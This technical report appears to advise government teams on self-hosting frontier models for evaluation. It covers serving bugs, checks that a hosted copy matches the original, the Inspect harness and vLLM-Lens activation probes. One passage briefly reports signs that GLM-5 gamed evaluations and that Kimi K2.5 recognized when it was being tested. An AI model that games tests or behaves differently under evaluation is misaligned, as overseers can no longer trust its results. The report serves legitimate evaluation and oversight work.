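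The first fault, which was unrelated to the type of chip, sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 made the problem much worse. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same one. In an evaluation, a fault like this would affect some tasks throughout and others not at all.

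The second fault came from a misconfigured performance optimization on TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the decline users were reporting. McAllister explains that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may miss it. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that would have helped them reproduce the faults. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and nobody immediately connected the rise in complaints on August 29 with that day's load-balancing change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes software engineer Mike Hearn, who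 was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. Such tests might well have caught the second fault, but the third was harder to reproduce.

### How the most likely token disappeared

Claude's serving software used top-p sampling, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. It kept the most likely tokens until their probabilities added up to the threshold, then drew one of them. Finding those tokens exactly requires sorting the vocabulary by probability, which was slow because the model was spread across tens of chips.

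Anthropic therefore used a shortcut called approximate top-k. Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Approx. Top-K*, describe its basic form. The software divides the list into parts, takes the largest number from each part and sorts only those. If two likely tokens are in the same part, the less likely one gets lost. But the most likely token in the whole list always survives, because it is the largest in its own part. Anthropic had accepted small errors among the least likely tokens. Instead, the most likely token sometimes vanished, for reasons that went back to the previous year:

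1. Claude computed the probabilities in a 16-bit format, while the TPU's vector units work in 32 bits. By default, XLA may keep the extra precision in some operations and not in others, so two operations could disagree about which token was the most likely. For example, a probability of 0.2004 becomes about 0.2002 in this 16-bit format. If one step set a cutoff at 0.2004 and another compared the 16-bit values with it, the best token would fail to reach its own score.
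2. In December 2024, engineers noticed that a token occasionally went missing when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround.
3. In late August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code. They believed they had fixed the cause, so they removed the workaround.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in the compiled top-k operation, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

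The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which by then was no longer much slower, and moved more operations to 32-bit precision.

Both TPU faults involved optimizations that a small evaluation team can do without. It can use exact sampling and accept a somewhat slower model. But the team won't have millions of users to notice strange answers, so it needs outputs from the developer's system to compare with its own.

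Anthropic has published at least two later incident reports, and neither involved a difference between chips. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) describes a network fault on December 14 that blocked requests for 78 minutes but did not make answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) covers three changes to the Claude Code product in March and April 2026. The changes did not affect the weights or the API, but users again saw what looked like a weaker model.

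### Gemini on Nvidia servers in customers' data centers

Google has ported Gemini, a closed model, from its own chips to Nvidia hardware that customers can keep on their premises. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced in April 2025 that Google was working with Nvidia to bring Gemini to Blackwell systems through Google Distributed Cloud. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported general availability on August 27 for air-gapped sites, which have no outside connection, and a preview for connected ones. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini 2.5 Pro the first proprietary frontier model available this way and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer the same for their latest models.

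In April 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a preview of the latest Gemini Flash models on B200 and B300 GPUs for connected customers. Google can clearly port its own models to GPUs. Less than five months passed between the first announcement and general availability, but those dates don't show when the engineering began or how many people it took. Google also had the advantage that its engineers could keep using JAX, which runs on Nvidia GPUs.

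The connected version has detailed public documentation. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains the hardware, while Google supplies, installs and manages the software. The hardware is one Dell server with eight H200 GPUs. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* lists the parts, including the power cords, and the software doesn't run on any other configuration. The customer installs the server and runs a hardware check that takes up to 15 minutes. A Google technician then visits to set up the software.

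The only model that Google Cloud lists for this setup is a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a 128,000-token context, although Shirodkar advertised contexts of a million tokens. Google doesn't publish the model's size, but the weights and cache presumably fit in the server's 1,128 GB of GPU memory. The customer has only black-box access, even on its own premises, because its programs can only send chat requests and list the available models. The server needs a constant internet connection and shuts the model down if it loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) warn that deploying the model may intermittently fail and tell customers to contact Google when it does.

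The air-gapped version works without the connection, and Shirodkar says it is authorized for US Secret and Top Secret work. It can be much larger. A Google datasheet describes a basic configuration of three racks with 21 general-purpose servers and one H100 server.

A smaller option followed in April 2026. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) described a Dell appliance with eight Nvidia GPUs that runs without a connection to the internet or Google's cloud. The cloud company Cirrascale offers it, and Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) reported that general availability was planned for late June or early July. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said customers would not get the performance of a TPU but would get more than enough.

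### Keeping the weights from the machine's owner

The owner of a server can normally read everything in its memory, which confidential computing is meant to prevent. In Google's product, the model runs inside a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off software environment on the server. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* says that Intel's TDX isolates this environment and encrypts its memory. Nvidia's recent GPUs have a similar protection. Buck says in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that this protection hides prompts and fine-tuning data even from the people who operate the machines.

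Encryption alone would not stop the machine's owner from starting altered software that copies the weights out. Remote attestation addresses this. Google Cloud describes a verification service that collects evidence about what the machine is running, compares it with approved values and issues a signed statement. Typically, the weights arrive encrypted, and a server releases the key to the approved environment only after receiving this statement. The environment then decrypts the weights in protected memory, so someone who copies the disks gets only encrypted data.

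Cirrascale's appliance also protects the model by keeping it in volatile memory instead of on a disk. According to the company, the machine turns itself off if it detects an intrusion, which erases the model. A power cut would erase it too, so a team would need a way to reload it before continuing a long evaluation.

The same protections rule out much of the research a government might want to do, because testers can't read activations, remove refusals or check the port's code themselves. In principle, a developer could approve an environment that also recorded activations or trained adapters while keeping the weights hidden. The developer would have to build those features, and Google's two public functions don't include them.

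### Ports by people outside the developer

Outsiders have moved open models to TPUs, but published accounts rarely say how long the work took or how many people it required. The repository *deepseek-r1-jax* contains a version of DeepSeek R1 rewritten in JAX and tested on 64 TPU chips, which shows that the largest open model of early 2025 could run on TPUs. Efficient serving took longer. In October 2025, ten months after DeepSeek-V3's release, LMSYS's *SGLang-Jax* (2025) still listed optimizing that model for TPUs as future work. By July 2026, the SGLang-Jax engine supported the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families, among others, according to LMSYS's *RadixArk Joins Forces with Google to Bring Full SGLang Features to TPUs* (2026).

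The best labor figure is for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights and the first that engineers optimized for TorchTPU. Ibarra and colleagues put the work at "hundreds of engineering hours" and thank 15 Google staff by name, along with a team from the company Inferact. Most of the changes they describe made the model faster, so a version that only had to run correctly would have taken less time. But the engineers were TPU specialists with access to the model's public code, and a team without those advantages might need longer. Kimi K3 was still on the list of planned models six weeks after its release.

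Google expects later ports to be much easier because its engineers now build models from reusable, already optimized parts. That is plausible for models made of familiar components, but K3 needed changes to all of SGLang's expert kernels even on Nvidia GPUs. Huawei itself announced support for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its Ascend chips, so that case doesn't show how long an outside team would need.

AI coding agents should reduce the labor of porting. qihqi suggests having them rewrite a PyTorch model in JAX on a GPU machine, where the agent can run both versions side by side and correct its own mistakes. The team would then move the JAX version to TPUs. A government with Nvidia GPUs would more often need to move a model from TPUs to GPUs. If the developer supplied JAX code, much of it should run on GPUs, but the team would have to replace the TPU kernels and check precision and sampling again.

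No one has published a measurement of how long it takes to port closed weights without the developer's code. Every port described here started with working code, and engineers could compare their results with the original's. With weights alone, a team could infer part of the architecture from the names and shapes of the arrays, but it would have to guess details such as the activation function, the scaling constants and how the model encodes each token's position. Some wrong guesses would produce gibberish, but others might produce a fluent model that is worse than the original, and without reference outputs the team might never find out.

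## Testing whether a copy gives the same answers as the original

Once a model is running on new machines, the team has to check whether its copy behaves like the developer's. Even a correct copy will give some answers that differ from the original's, because the same weights on the same server can produce many different answers to one prompt. The team therefore can't just send the same prompts to both and check that the answers match. It needs tests that separate this harmless variation from faults that change what the model can do.

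### Why a correct copy can give different answers

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits, and one token's score is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04. If the chip starts with the 10.0, each 0.04 disappears in the rounding. If it adds the small numbers first, they count:

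*(((10.0 + 0.04) + 0.04) + 0.04) + 0.04 → 10.0*

*10.0 + (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 10.16 → 10.2*

If the best competing token scores 10.1, the software picks that token in the first case but not in the second, even at a temperature of zero, where the highest score is always chosen. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the two answers can become very different. Real chips usually add with more digits than this, so the choice changes only when two tokens have nearly equal scores.

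*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation on a single server to batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together. Each GPU core can do a whole sum when there are many requests, but when there are few, the kernel splits long sums among several cores to keep them busy and then adds the partial results, which changes the order of addition. Users can't control how many other requests the server is handling.

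Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With special kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, these kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. This slowdown is acceptable while a team is looking for faults, because any remaining variation must have another cause. However, the kernels don't make two different kinds of chip give the same answers.

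### Faults in prompts and tool calls

Rounding produces different answers but not generally worse ones. Mistakes in the text around the model do much more damage. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot AI's own service by running Kimi K2 on vLLM. On a test of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service made 1,286 valid tool calls and the copy made 218. There were three causes:

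- A chat prompt should end with markers that open the model's turn. K2's template adds them only when it receives a certain setting. vLLM discarded this setting as a security precaution because the template code did not declare it by name. The model then continued the user's text instead of replying.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's program code into the prompt.
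- K2 expects labels such as "functions.search:2" on tool calls. When an earlier part of the conversation used another style, the model sometimes copied it and wrote "search:2", and vLLM threw away the whole call. Moonshot's service avoids this by relabelling old calls before the model sees them.

The engineer found the first fault by building the prompt separately and sending it as plain text, which made most of the failures disappear. After Moonshot's staff corrected the template, the copy attempted 1,325 tool calls, close to the official figure, but 318 of them failed validation. A team that only counted calls would have thought the copy was nearly perfect. Some of the failed calls were for tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's service has a component that blocks the model from naming such tools, and vLLM had nothing like it. The original that a copy has to match can therefore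 include software that doesn't come with the weights.

NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* suggests a way to sort tool-calling failures by likely cause. If the model's raw tool-call text appears in an ordinary reply, the parser is probably at fault. If the reply is well formed but doesn't follow the requested steps, the cause is more likely the engine or the model.

It is easier to spot that a model has stopped reasoning from the length of its output than from its score. In the Kimi K3 test where vLLM's JSON mode stopped the model from reasoning, Kummer measured an average of about 180 output tokens per call, compared with about 1,500 after the fix. Comparing average lengths with the developer's figures takes almost no work.

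### The same weights in six engines

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much the choice of inference engine matters when everything else stays the same. They ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion weights in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, and used Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. All the main tests used one H100, 16-bit weights, a temperature of zero and one request at a time, and the researchers applied the prompt template themselves.

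The largest gap was on the GSM8K mathematics problems, for a 7-billion-weight reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1. It scored 78.5 percent in the reference library, about the same in vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, 73.5 percent in LMDeploy and 61.9 percent in Ollama. Ollama was adding an extra start marker to prompts that already had one, even in the mode meant to leave prompts unchanged. Removing the extra marker raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty by default, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. This is harmful in mathematics, where a model has to repeat numbers, and switching it off raised the score by 11.7 points.

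Differences remained after the researchers corrected such defaults. Reusing stored results for repeated prompt text, a common way to save time, changes the order in which numbers are added. Turning off this reuse raised the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, by 3.5 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 in llama.cpp. None of the numerical optimizations consistently helped or hurt. Pape and colleagues compared the engines layer by layer and found small differences that built up until the most likely token changed, rather than a single faulty layer.

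Total scores also understate the disagreement. Ollama scored 17 points below the reference on GSM8K, but its answers differed from the reference's on 27 percent of the questions. On JailbreakBench, which measures how often adversarial prompts get past a model's safeguards, the same model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 points between engines. A government team could mistake a difference of that size for a real change in a model's safety. Each model in this study fit on one GPU, so the study does not directly measure the differences for a trillion-weight model on several nodes, where errors can occur in more places.

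### One open model at many hosting companies

Comparisons of hosting companies cover larger models but control fewer variables, because each company chooses its own chips, engine and settings. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested the model on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition 32 times through each company's service. The chart that Willison reproduced shows median scores of 93.3 percent at six companies, 83.3 at Amazon, 80.0 at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7 at the lowest-scoring company. Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, cited a result that also put Amazon 6.3 points behind the leader on GPQA-Diamond, and added that higher scores appeared later. This suggests much of the gap came from a fixable fault in the first weeks.

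Smaller gaps have lasted, and *Token Arena* (2026) found that 19 services running the same model differed by up to 9.5 points on AIME 2025 and 4.8 points on a broader measure of quality. These ranges probably overstate the effect of the software, because the best and worst of 19 services would differ somewhat by chance and each AIME question is worth 3.3 points. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began scoring hosting companies against its own copy of the official weights, for models including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. This works for open models because anyone can set up the reference copy.

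Developers have also started to supply tests. After users reported strange scores for Kimi models, Moonshot AI found that wrong sampling settings caused a significant share of them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies serving Kimi K2 matched the official tool-calling behavior only 61 to 72 percent of the time on a rough measure. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the resulting test suite, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which has six checks that each target particular faults.

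The first check covers settings. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, it sends requests with forbidden values, such as a different temperature, and passes a server only if the server refuses them. A five-minute reading test then checks that image input works, and a second image benchmark checks how the server prepares pictures. AIME 2025, with answers of up to 98,304 tokens, exposes cache faults and quantization damage that short answers don't reveal. The fifth check compares tool calls with those from the official service. The last is a full coding test with an agent, which Moonshot has not published because it depends on an isolated environment for running code. The suite took about 15 hours on two nodes with eight H20s each, so computing time is a small obstacle. The reference results are harder to replace because only Moonshot could provide them.

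### What CAISI's GPQA-Diamond check could detect

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s and B200s in the cloud, with the settings the developer recommends. To rule out errors in its installation, it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond. The model scored 90 percent in CAISI's test. The standard error of such a score, the typical size of its random variation, is about 2 points:

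*√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 198) = 0.021*

With the usual 95 percent margin, a single run would have to score more than about 4 points below the developer's result before the team could call the difference a fault. If a fault lowered the copy's true score by 10 points, the team would detect it in one run 98 percent of the time. They would detect a 5-point drop about 63 percent of the time, and a 2-point drop only about 17 percent.

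These figures treat the developer's score as exact and every answer as an independent draw. Real runs vary less, because a model gets most questions either right every time or wrong every time. Repeating the test also helps: under the same assumptions, about ten runs would detect a 2-point loss four times out of five. Moonshot's AIME check averages 32 runs of 30 questions, which gives a standard error of 0.4 points at its reference score of 98.4 percent. CAISI's report gives neither the number of runs nor the remaining difference from DeepSeek's score.

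The check is also limited because GPQA-Diamond consists of short questions with no tool calls, and more runs would not fix that. The missing markers in Kimi K2 would probably have lowered the score, but the other two Kimi K2 faults arise only in conversations with tools or unusual message histories. In agentic tests, CAISI let the model use up to a million tokens (weighted by type) per task. If a fault spoiled 1 percent of tool calls, about 63 percent of tasks with 100 calls would hit it at least once. The model might recover from many of those errors, but the fault would not affect the GPQA-Diamond score.

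CAISI rated V4 Pro lower on some of its agentic tests than DeepSeek's own results suggest. The report contains no evidence of a serving fault, but one could still explain a small part of the gap even though the GPQA-Diamond scores match.

### Comparing tokens instead of scores

A benchmark scores an answer of thousands of tokens only as right or wrong, so comparing the tokens themselves uses far more of the information. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, one system generates text and a second, trusted system checks whether it would have produced the same token at each point. The second system can process the whole text at once, as in prefill, which is much faster than generating it.

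Random sampling would normally make such a comparison useless. Many engines sample by adding a random number, scaled by the temperature T, to every token's score and picking the highest total. If both systems start from the same random seed, they add the same numbers, so any disagreement has to come from the model's scores. The method measures the size of each disagreement:

*gap = (score + T × noise) of the checker's choice − (score + T × noise) of the generated token*

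The gap is zero when both systems choose the same token, which they did for more than 98 percent of tokens when nothing was wrong. The team averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for correct installations.

The table shows how well this worked on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, where the correct runs came from two kinds of GPU. Each figure is the probability that text from the altered system gets a worse average than text from a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

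| Change to the system | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KV cache at 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The method can therefore detect quantization in less text than one long reasoning answer. It was poor at detecting the small temperature change, although the results improved when both systems used the same hardware and engine. Comparing activations is even more sensitive. Karvonen and colleagues combine each token's activations in fixed random proportions to make a short fingerprint, and they could detect 4-bit weights from two tokens.

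A copy can differ detectably from the original without being worse. When Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, one was close to the 16-bit reference and another was close to an 8-bit version, as both had advertised. The other three differed more, and two of those were using an older prompt template. The comparison showed that these services had a different setup, but not whether they were worse. The texts in the main experiments also had at most 512 generated tokens, so the results don't cover faults that appear only in very long conversations, a limitation that matters for agents.

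The same judgment applies to quantization. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, so a team using the official files is running the model as intended. If a team instead quantizes a 16-bit closed model to 4 bits to fit its machines, it has changed the model and should measure the effect before trusting any result.

### A stronger acceptance test for closed weights

Together, these methods could form a test that a team completes before its first experiment. A developer that hands over weights would have to supply some of the test material.

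| Step | Faults it can reveal | Needed from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the token numbers of sample prompts | Wrong tokenizer or template, damaged tool histories | Correct token numbers |
| Replay the developer's answers | Wrong weights, quantization, arithmetic errors | Answers with token probabilities |
| Compare activations after each layer | The place where an error starts | Activations for a few prompts |
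| Check text that the copy generates | Decode and sampling faults | Nothing, if the earlier steps succeed |
| Run long prompts and tool conversations | Cache and parser faults | Reference results and a list of extra service components |
| Repeat benchmarks | Any remaining loss of ability | Score for each question, with settings |

The token IDs should be compared first, because every later comparison is meaningless if the copy receives the wrong prompt. The sample conversations should include system instructions, earlier reasoning, empty messages and several rounds of tool calls.

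For the replay, the developer could send a few hundred answers with the probabilities of the 20 or so most likely tokens at each position. It should generate them on at least two of its own installations, so the team can see how much correct systems differ. The choice of baseline matters because Karvonen and colleagues found that, for the Qwen model, the Hugging Face library differed from vLLM by about as much as an 8-bit cache did.

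Layer-by-layer comparison is mainly useful when the replay fails. Rounding differences should grow gradually from layer to layer, while a wrong constant or a transposed matrix should cause a sudden jump at the first layer it affects. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, the 16-bit activations of 100 tokens after each of the 61 layers take up only 87 MB. Sharing these activations reveals no new secrets, since anyone who has the weights and a correct implementation can compute them.

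Replaying the developer's answers tests how the copy processes existing text, but evaluations depend on how it generates new text, and decode often uses different kernels. The team can test generation in two stages. It first gets a slow, simple version of the model to agree with the developer's material, then uses that version to check text generated by the fast engine. After the first stage, the team can check generated text without the developer and doesn't have to reveal its own test prompts, which may be classified.

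The fast engine should run at the batch sizes and text lengths of the planned evaluation, since some faults, like the one in Anthropic's TPU compiler, appear only under certain loads. The developer's reference answers should include some at context lengths near the longest the evaluation will use. The tool-call tests should compare each call and its arguments with the developer's, not just the number of calls.

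Without the developer's help, a team can still check its settings, look for malformed prompts and measure how much its own results vary. If the model is open, the team can also compare its copy's answers with those from the developer's public service, as Kummer did. It can make a similar comparison for a closed model that is already on sale. But officials often test unreleased versions or versions with fewer safeguards, which should answer some prompts differently from the public one. Only the developer can provide a matching reference for those versions.

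The team should keep the replay set and run it again after every change to the engine, driver or hardware. Replaying a few hundred answers takes minutes on a machine that is already running, and a change in the average gap will usually appear long before anyone notices a lower benchmark score.

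## Software for evaluations and for reading a model's internal activity

A faithful copy of a model only turns text into more text, so the team needs more software to run experiments. Testing the model's behavior requires an evaluation harness, and studying its internals requires a way to read or change activations while the inference engine runs. Free tools exist for both. The harness should need almost no changes to work with a closed model, but the tools for internals depend heavily on how engineers wrote the model's code.

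### One hacking task in Inspect

Inspect, an open-source program that the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs, is the obvious choice for a government team running evaluations. The *Inspect* documentation defines an evaluation as a task with three parts: a dataset of prompts and target answers, a solver that gets the model to produce its own answers, and a scorer that grades them. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Inspect works with over 20 model providers and with local vLLM and SGLang servers, so a team can run the same test on its own copy of a model and on the developer's public service by changing one setting.

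One example in the documentation is a capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text (the flag) on a Linux machine. With a self-hosted model, it goes like this:

1. Inspect reads the challenge from the dataset, starts a fresh, isolated Docker container and copies the challenge's files into it.
2. It sends the engine the instructions, the challenge and descriptions of two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python. The engine puts them into the model's prompt format.
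3. The model reasons and asks for a tool call, such as a command that lists files. The engine's parser recognizes the request and passes it to Inspect as structured data.
4. Inspect runs the command in the container, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the engine. Steps 3 and 4 repeat.
5. The model submits an answer. If it is wrong, the model can try again, up to three attempts in all. The task ends after 30 messages even if the model has not found the flag.
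6. The scorer marks the answer correct if it contains the flag. Inspect saves the whole conversation in a log, which the team can read in a viewer.

Inspect's main process stays outside the container and handles each tool call. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* page, the resulting shell commands or Python code can run in a separate environment for each task. A team that runs 100 tasks at once therefore needs room for 100 containers, which ordinary servers without GPUs can provide. Containers share the host machine's operating system kernel, so a team testing a model's hacking ability may prefer full virtual machines, which Inspect supports through Proxmox and similar systems. The institute built its own sandbox plugins because some existing products could run Python securely but kept the agent from using files or the internet.

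Some harness settings can lower a score just as a serving fault can. A 30-message limit allows about 14 commands if the model runs one at a time, so a parser that corrupts a few calls uses up much of the allowance. A time limit penalizes a model on a slow server. Grading free-text answers often requires a second model, but one of Inspect's standard scorers uses the model under test by default, so a damaged copy would grade its own answers. If the prompts are classified, the team can't send them to a commercial service, so it may have to host another model just for grading.

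If the server crashes during a task, the team should run the task again, but rerunning tasks that the model failed would inflate its score. The logs help the team tell crashes from model failures and spot tool-call faults like the ones in vLLM's copy of Kimi K2.

A new team has little reason to write its own harness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, gave up its internal framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Apollo said that Inspect's secure sandboxes for agents and its interpretability tools would have taken it months to build.

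### Why fast engines hide activations

In plain PyTorch, reading activations is easy. A researcher attaches a small function called a hook to a part of the model, and PyTorch passes that part's output to the function every time it runs. Inference engines get their speed from techniques that interfere with this. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found four of them in its way when it adapted SGLang to read activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes them:

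- The engine joins tokens from many requests into one long list, so a hook receives rows of numbers without knowing which request each row belongs to.
- It cuts long prompts into chunks, so the activations for one document arrive in several pieces.
- Tensor parallelism leaves each GPU with a partial result at some points in a layer and an identical full copy at others.
- The engine records its sequence of GPU kernels once, as a "CUDA graph", and replays it with little involvement from the CPU. An ordinary Python hook doesn't run during the replay.

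Attention scores, which measure how much each token draws on each earlier one, are even harder to get because a fast engine never stores them. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) explain in *OrigaMI* that the standard attention kernel, FlashAttention, calculates the scores in small blocks on the chip, uses each block at once and discards it. Keeping them all would take too much memory. For a 100,000-token prompt, the full table of scores for one attention head in one layer has 10 billion entries, which take up 20 GB at 16 bits each.

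Blum and colleagues wrote a modified kernel that keeps only the scores above a chosen threshold. Each token's scores add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can reach a threshold of 0.01, however long the prompt is. The kernel increased the average time between output tokens by 4.9 percent on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, compared with 22.7 percent for calculating the scores a second time.

The volume of data is another obstacle. Each layer of DeepSeek-V3 outputs 14,336 bytes per token, so saving the output of all 61 layers for an evaluation with 10 million output tokens would take 8.7 TB. Saving a single layer would take 143 GB. The model slows down sharply if the GPU has to wait for each transfer to the CPU, so the fastest tools first copy activations to a spare area of GPU memory and then move them out in the background.

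Reading activations can also change the model's output slightly. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, checked each reading point in a small Qwen model running on vLLM. Reading at most points left the output bit-for-bit identical. Reading the attention queries or keys in 16-bit mode changed it, because the engine had to round and store a number that it would otherwise have passed straight to the next operation. A team that compares runs with and without hooks should know about this effect.

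### The cost of using research libraries

The popular research libraries TransformerLens and nnsight let researchers access almost any activation, but usually without the inference engine's optimizations. Blum and colleagues measured the slowdown from changing the activations in one layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama model. Compared with unmodified vLLM, the time between tokens rose by 154 percent with nnsight and 443 percent with TransformerLens. It rose by 1.2 percent with their own system, which builds the change into the CUDA graph.

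Yu and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 39 percent when nnsight read one activation per layer, and 62 percent when it read at seven points per layer. They compared it with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is already much slower than vLLM, so the 39 percent figure leaves out most of the speed a team would lose by giving up a fast engine.

Researchers can tolerate this on small models. Large models must also be divided among machines, and *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods for reading and steering activations as largely incompatible with realistic multi-GPU inference on models with more than 10 billion weights. Several tools, including one from UK AISI, have since reduced that incompatibility.

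### How vLLM-Lens works

UK AISI released vLLM-Lens, a free add-on for vLLM, in 2026. Its package page, *vLLM-lens*, names Alan Cooney as the developer and credits Sid Black with the idea of extending vLLM's worker processes. It was developed partly because some behavior seems to appear only in large models. Researchers had found signs that GLM-5 was gaming evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 recognized when it was being evaluated, but they did not find the same in smaller models.

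vLLM-Lens works on the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. Each attention step and each set of experts adds its result to it. The tool supports three main uses. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in the activations, such as one that tends to appear when the model is lying. Steering adds a chosen set of numbers to the stream to push the model toward or away from some behavior. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions in plain language about activations that a researcher inserts into it.

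A request to vLLM-Lens looks like an ordinary request with extra arguments that list the layers to read or the steering vectors to apply. The add-on attaches its hooks inside vLLM's workers (usually one per GPU) when the first such request arrives. After that, most of the difficulty is in tracking which tokens belong to which request.

Suppose vLLM processes three requests together. Request A has a new five-token prompt, B is in the middle of an answer and needs one token, and C has a four-token prompt. vLLM joins them into a list of ten rows and records where each request begins and ends:

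*A: rows 0–4, B: row 5, C: rows 6–9*

vLLM-Lens reads these boundaries, along with the ID of each request. If the researcher wants to steer A and read B, it adds the steering vector to rows 0 to 4, copies row 5 and leaves C alone. The boundaries change at every step as requests come and go, so it looks them up each time.

Under tensor parallelism, the GPUs all hold the same residual stream after an all-reduce, so vLLM-Lens reads it from only one of them. It has to apply steering on all of them, or their copies would no longer match. Under pipeline parallelism, it keeps the activations compressed in ordinary system memory until the answer is complete, then collects them from the machines that hold the relevant layers. vLLM sometimes computes tokens past the end of an answer, so vLLM-Lens also removes the extra activations.

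vLLM-Lens plugs into Inspect as a model provider, so one evaluation can combine both kinds of test. In the hacking task above, Inspect could score whether the model found the flag while a probe checked the same conversation for signs of deception. Without such a tool, researchers commonly generated the answers in vLLM and then loaded the model again in Transformers to study it.

### Tests of vLLM-Lens on one GPU and on several nodes

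The developers' single-GPU test used OPT-30B, an older 30-billion-weight model from Facebook. Each tool generated 1,000 answers to prompts from a public dataset and saved one layer's activations for every token. vLLM-Lens was

- 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers
- 10.6 times as fast as the version of nnsight that runs on vLLM
- 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens
- about 20 percent slower than plain vLLM, which saved no activations.

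At those ratios, an evaluation that takes half an hour in plain vLLM would take just under 40 minutes in vLLM-Lens, about five hours in Transformers and more than a day in TransformerLens.

The developers warn that their results may favor vLLM-Lens because they ran every test on the Isambard cluster, where they had also tuned the tool. The way they set the batch size for the Transformers-based libraries may favor it too. They started at 512 requests and halved the number until the run fitted in memory, so a library could end up with little more than half the batch it had room for. They expect vLLM-Lens to have a larger advantage in real audits, where different requests in one batch need steering, probes or neither, but they did not measure this.

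The comparison with nnsight is already out of date. In a provisional test, a newer version of nnsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and 1.9 times slower on four.

For larger models, the developers ran three lie-detection probes on a dataset of 371 role-playing samples, using nodes with four H100s each:

| Model | Weights | Nodes | Pipeline stages | GPUs per stage (tensor parallelism) | Minutes |
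|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 (8 bits) | 745 billion | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4:26 |

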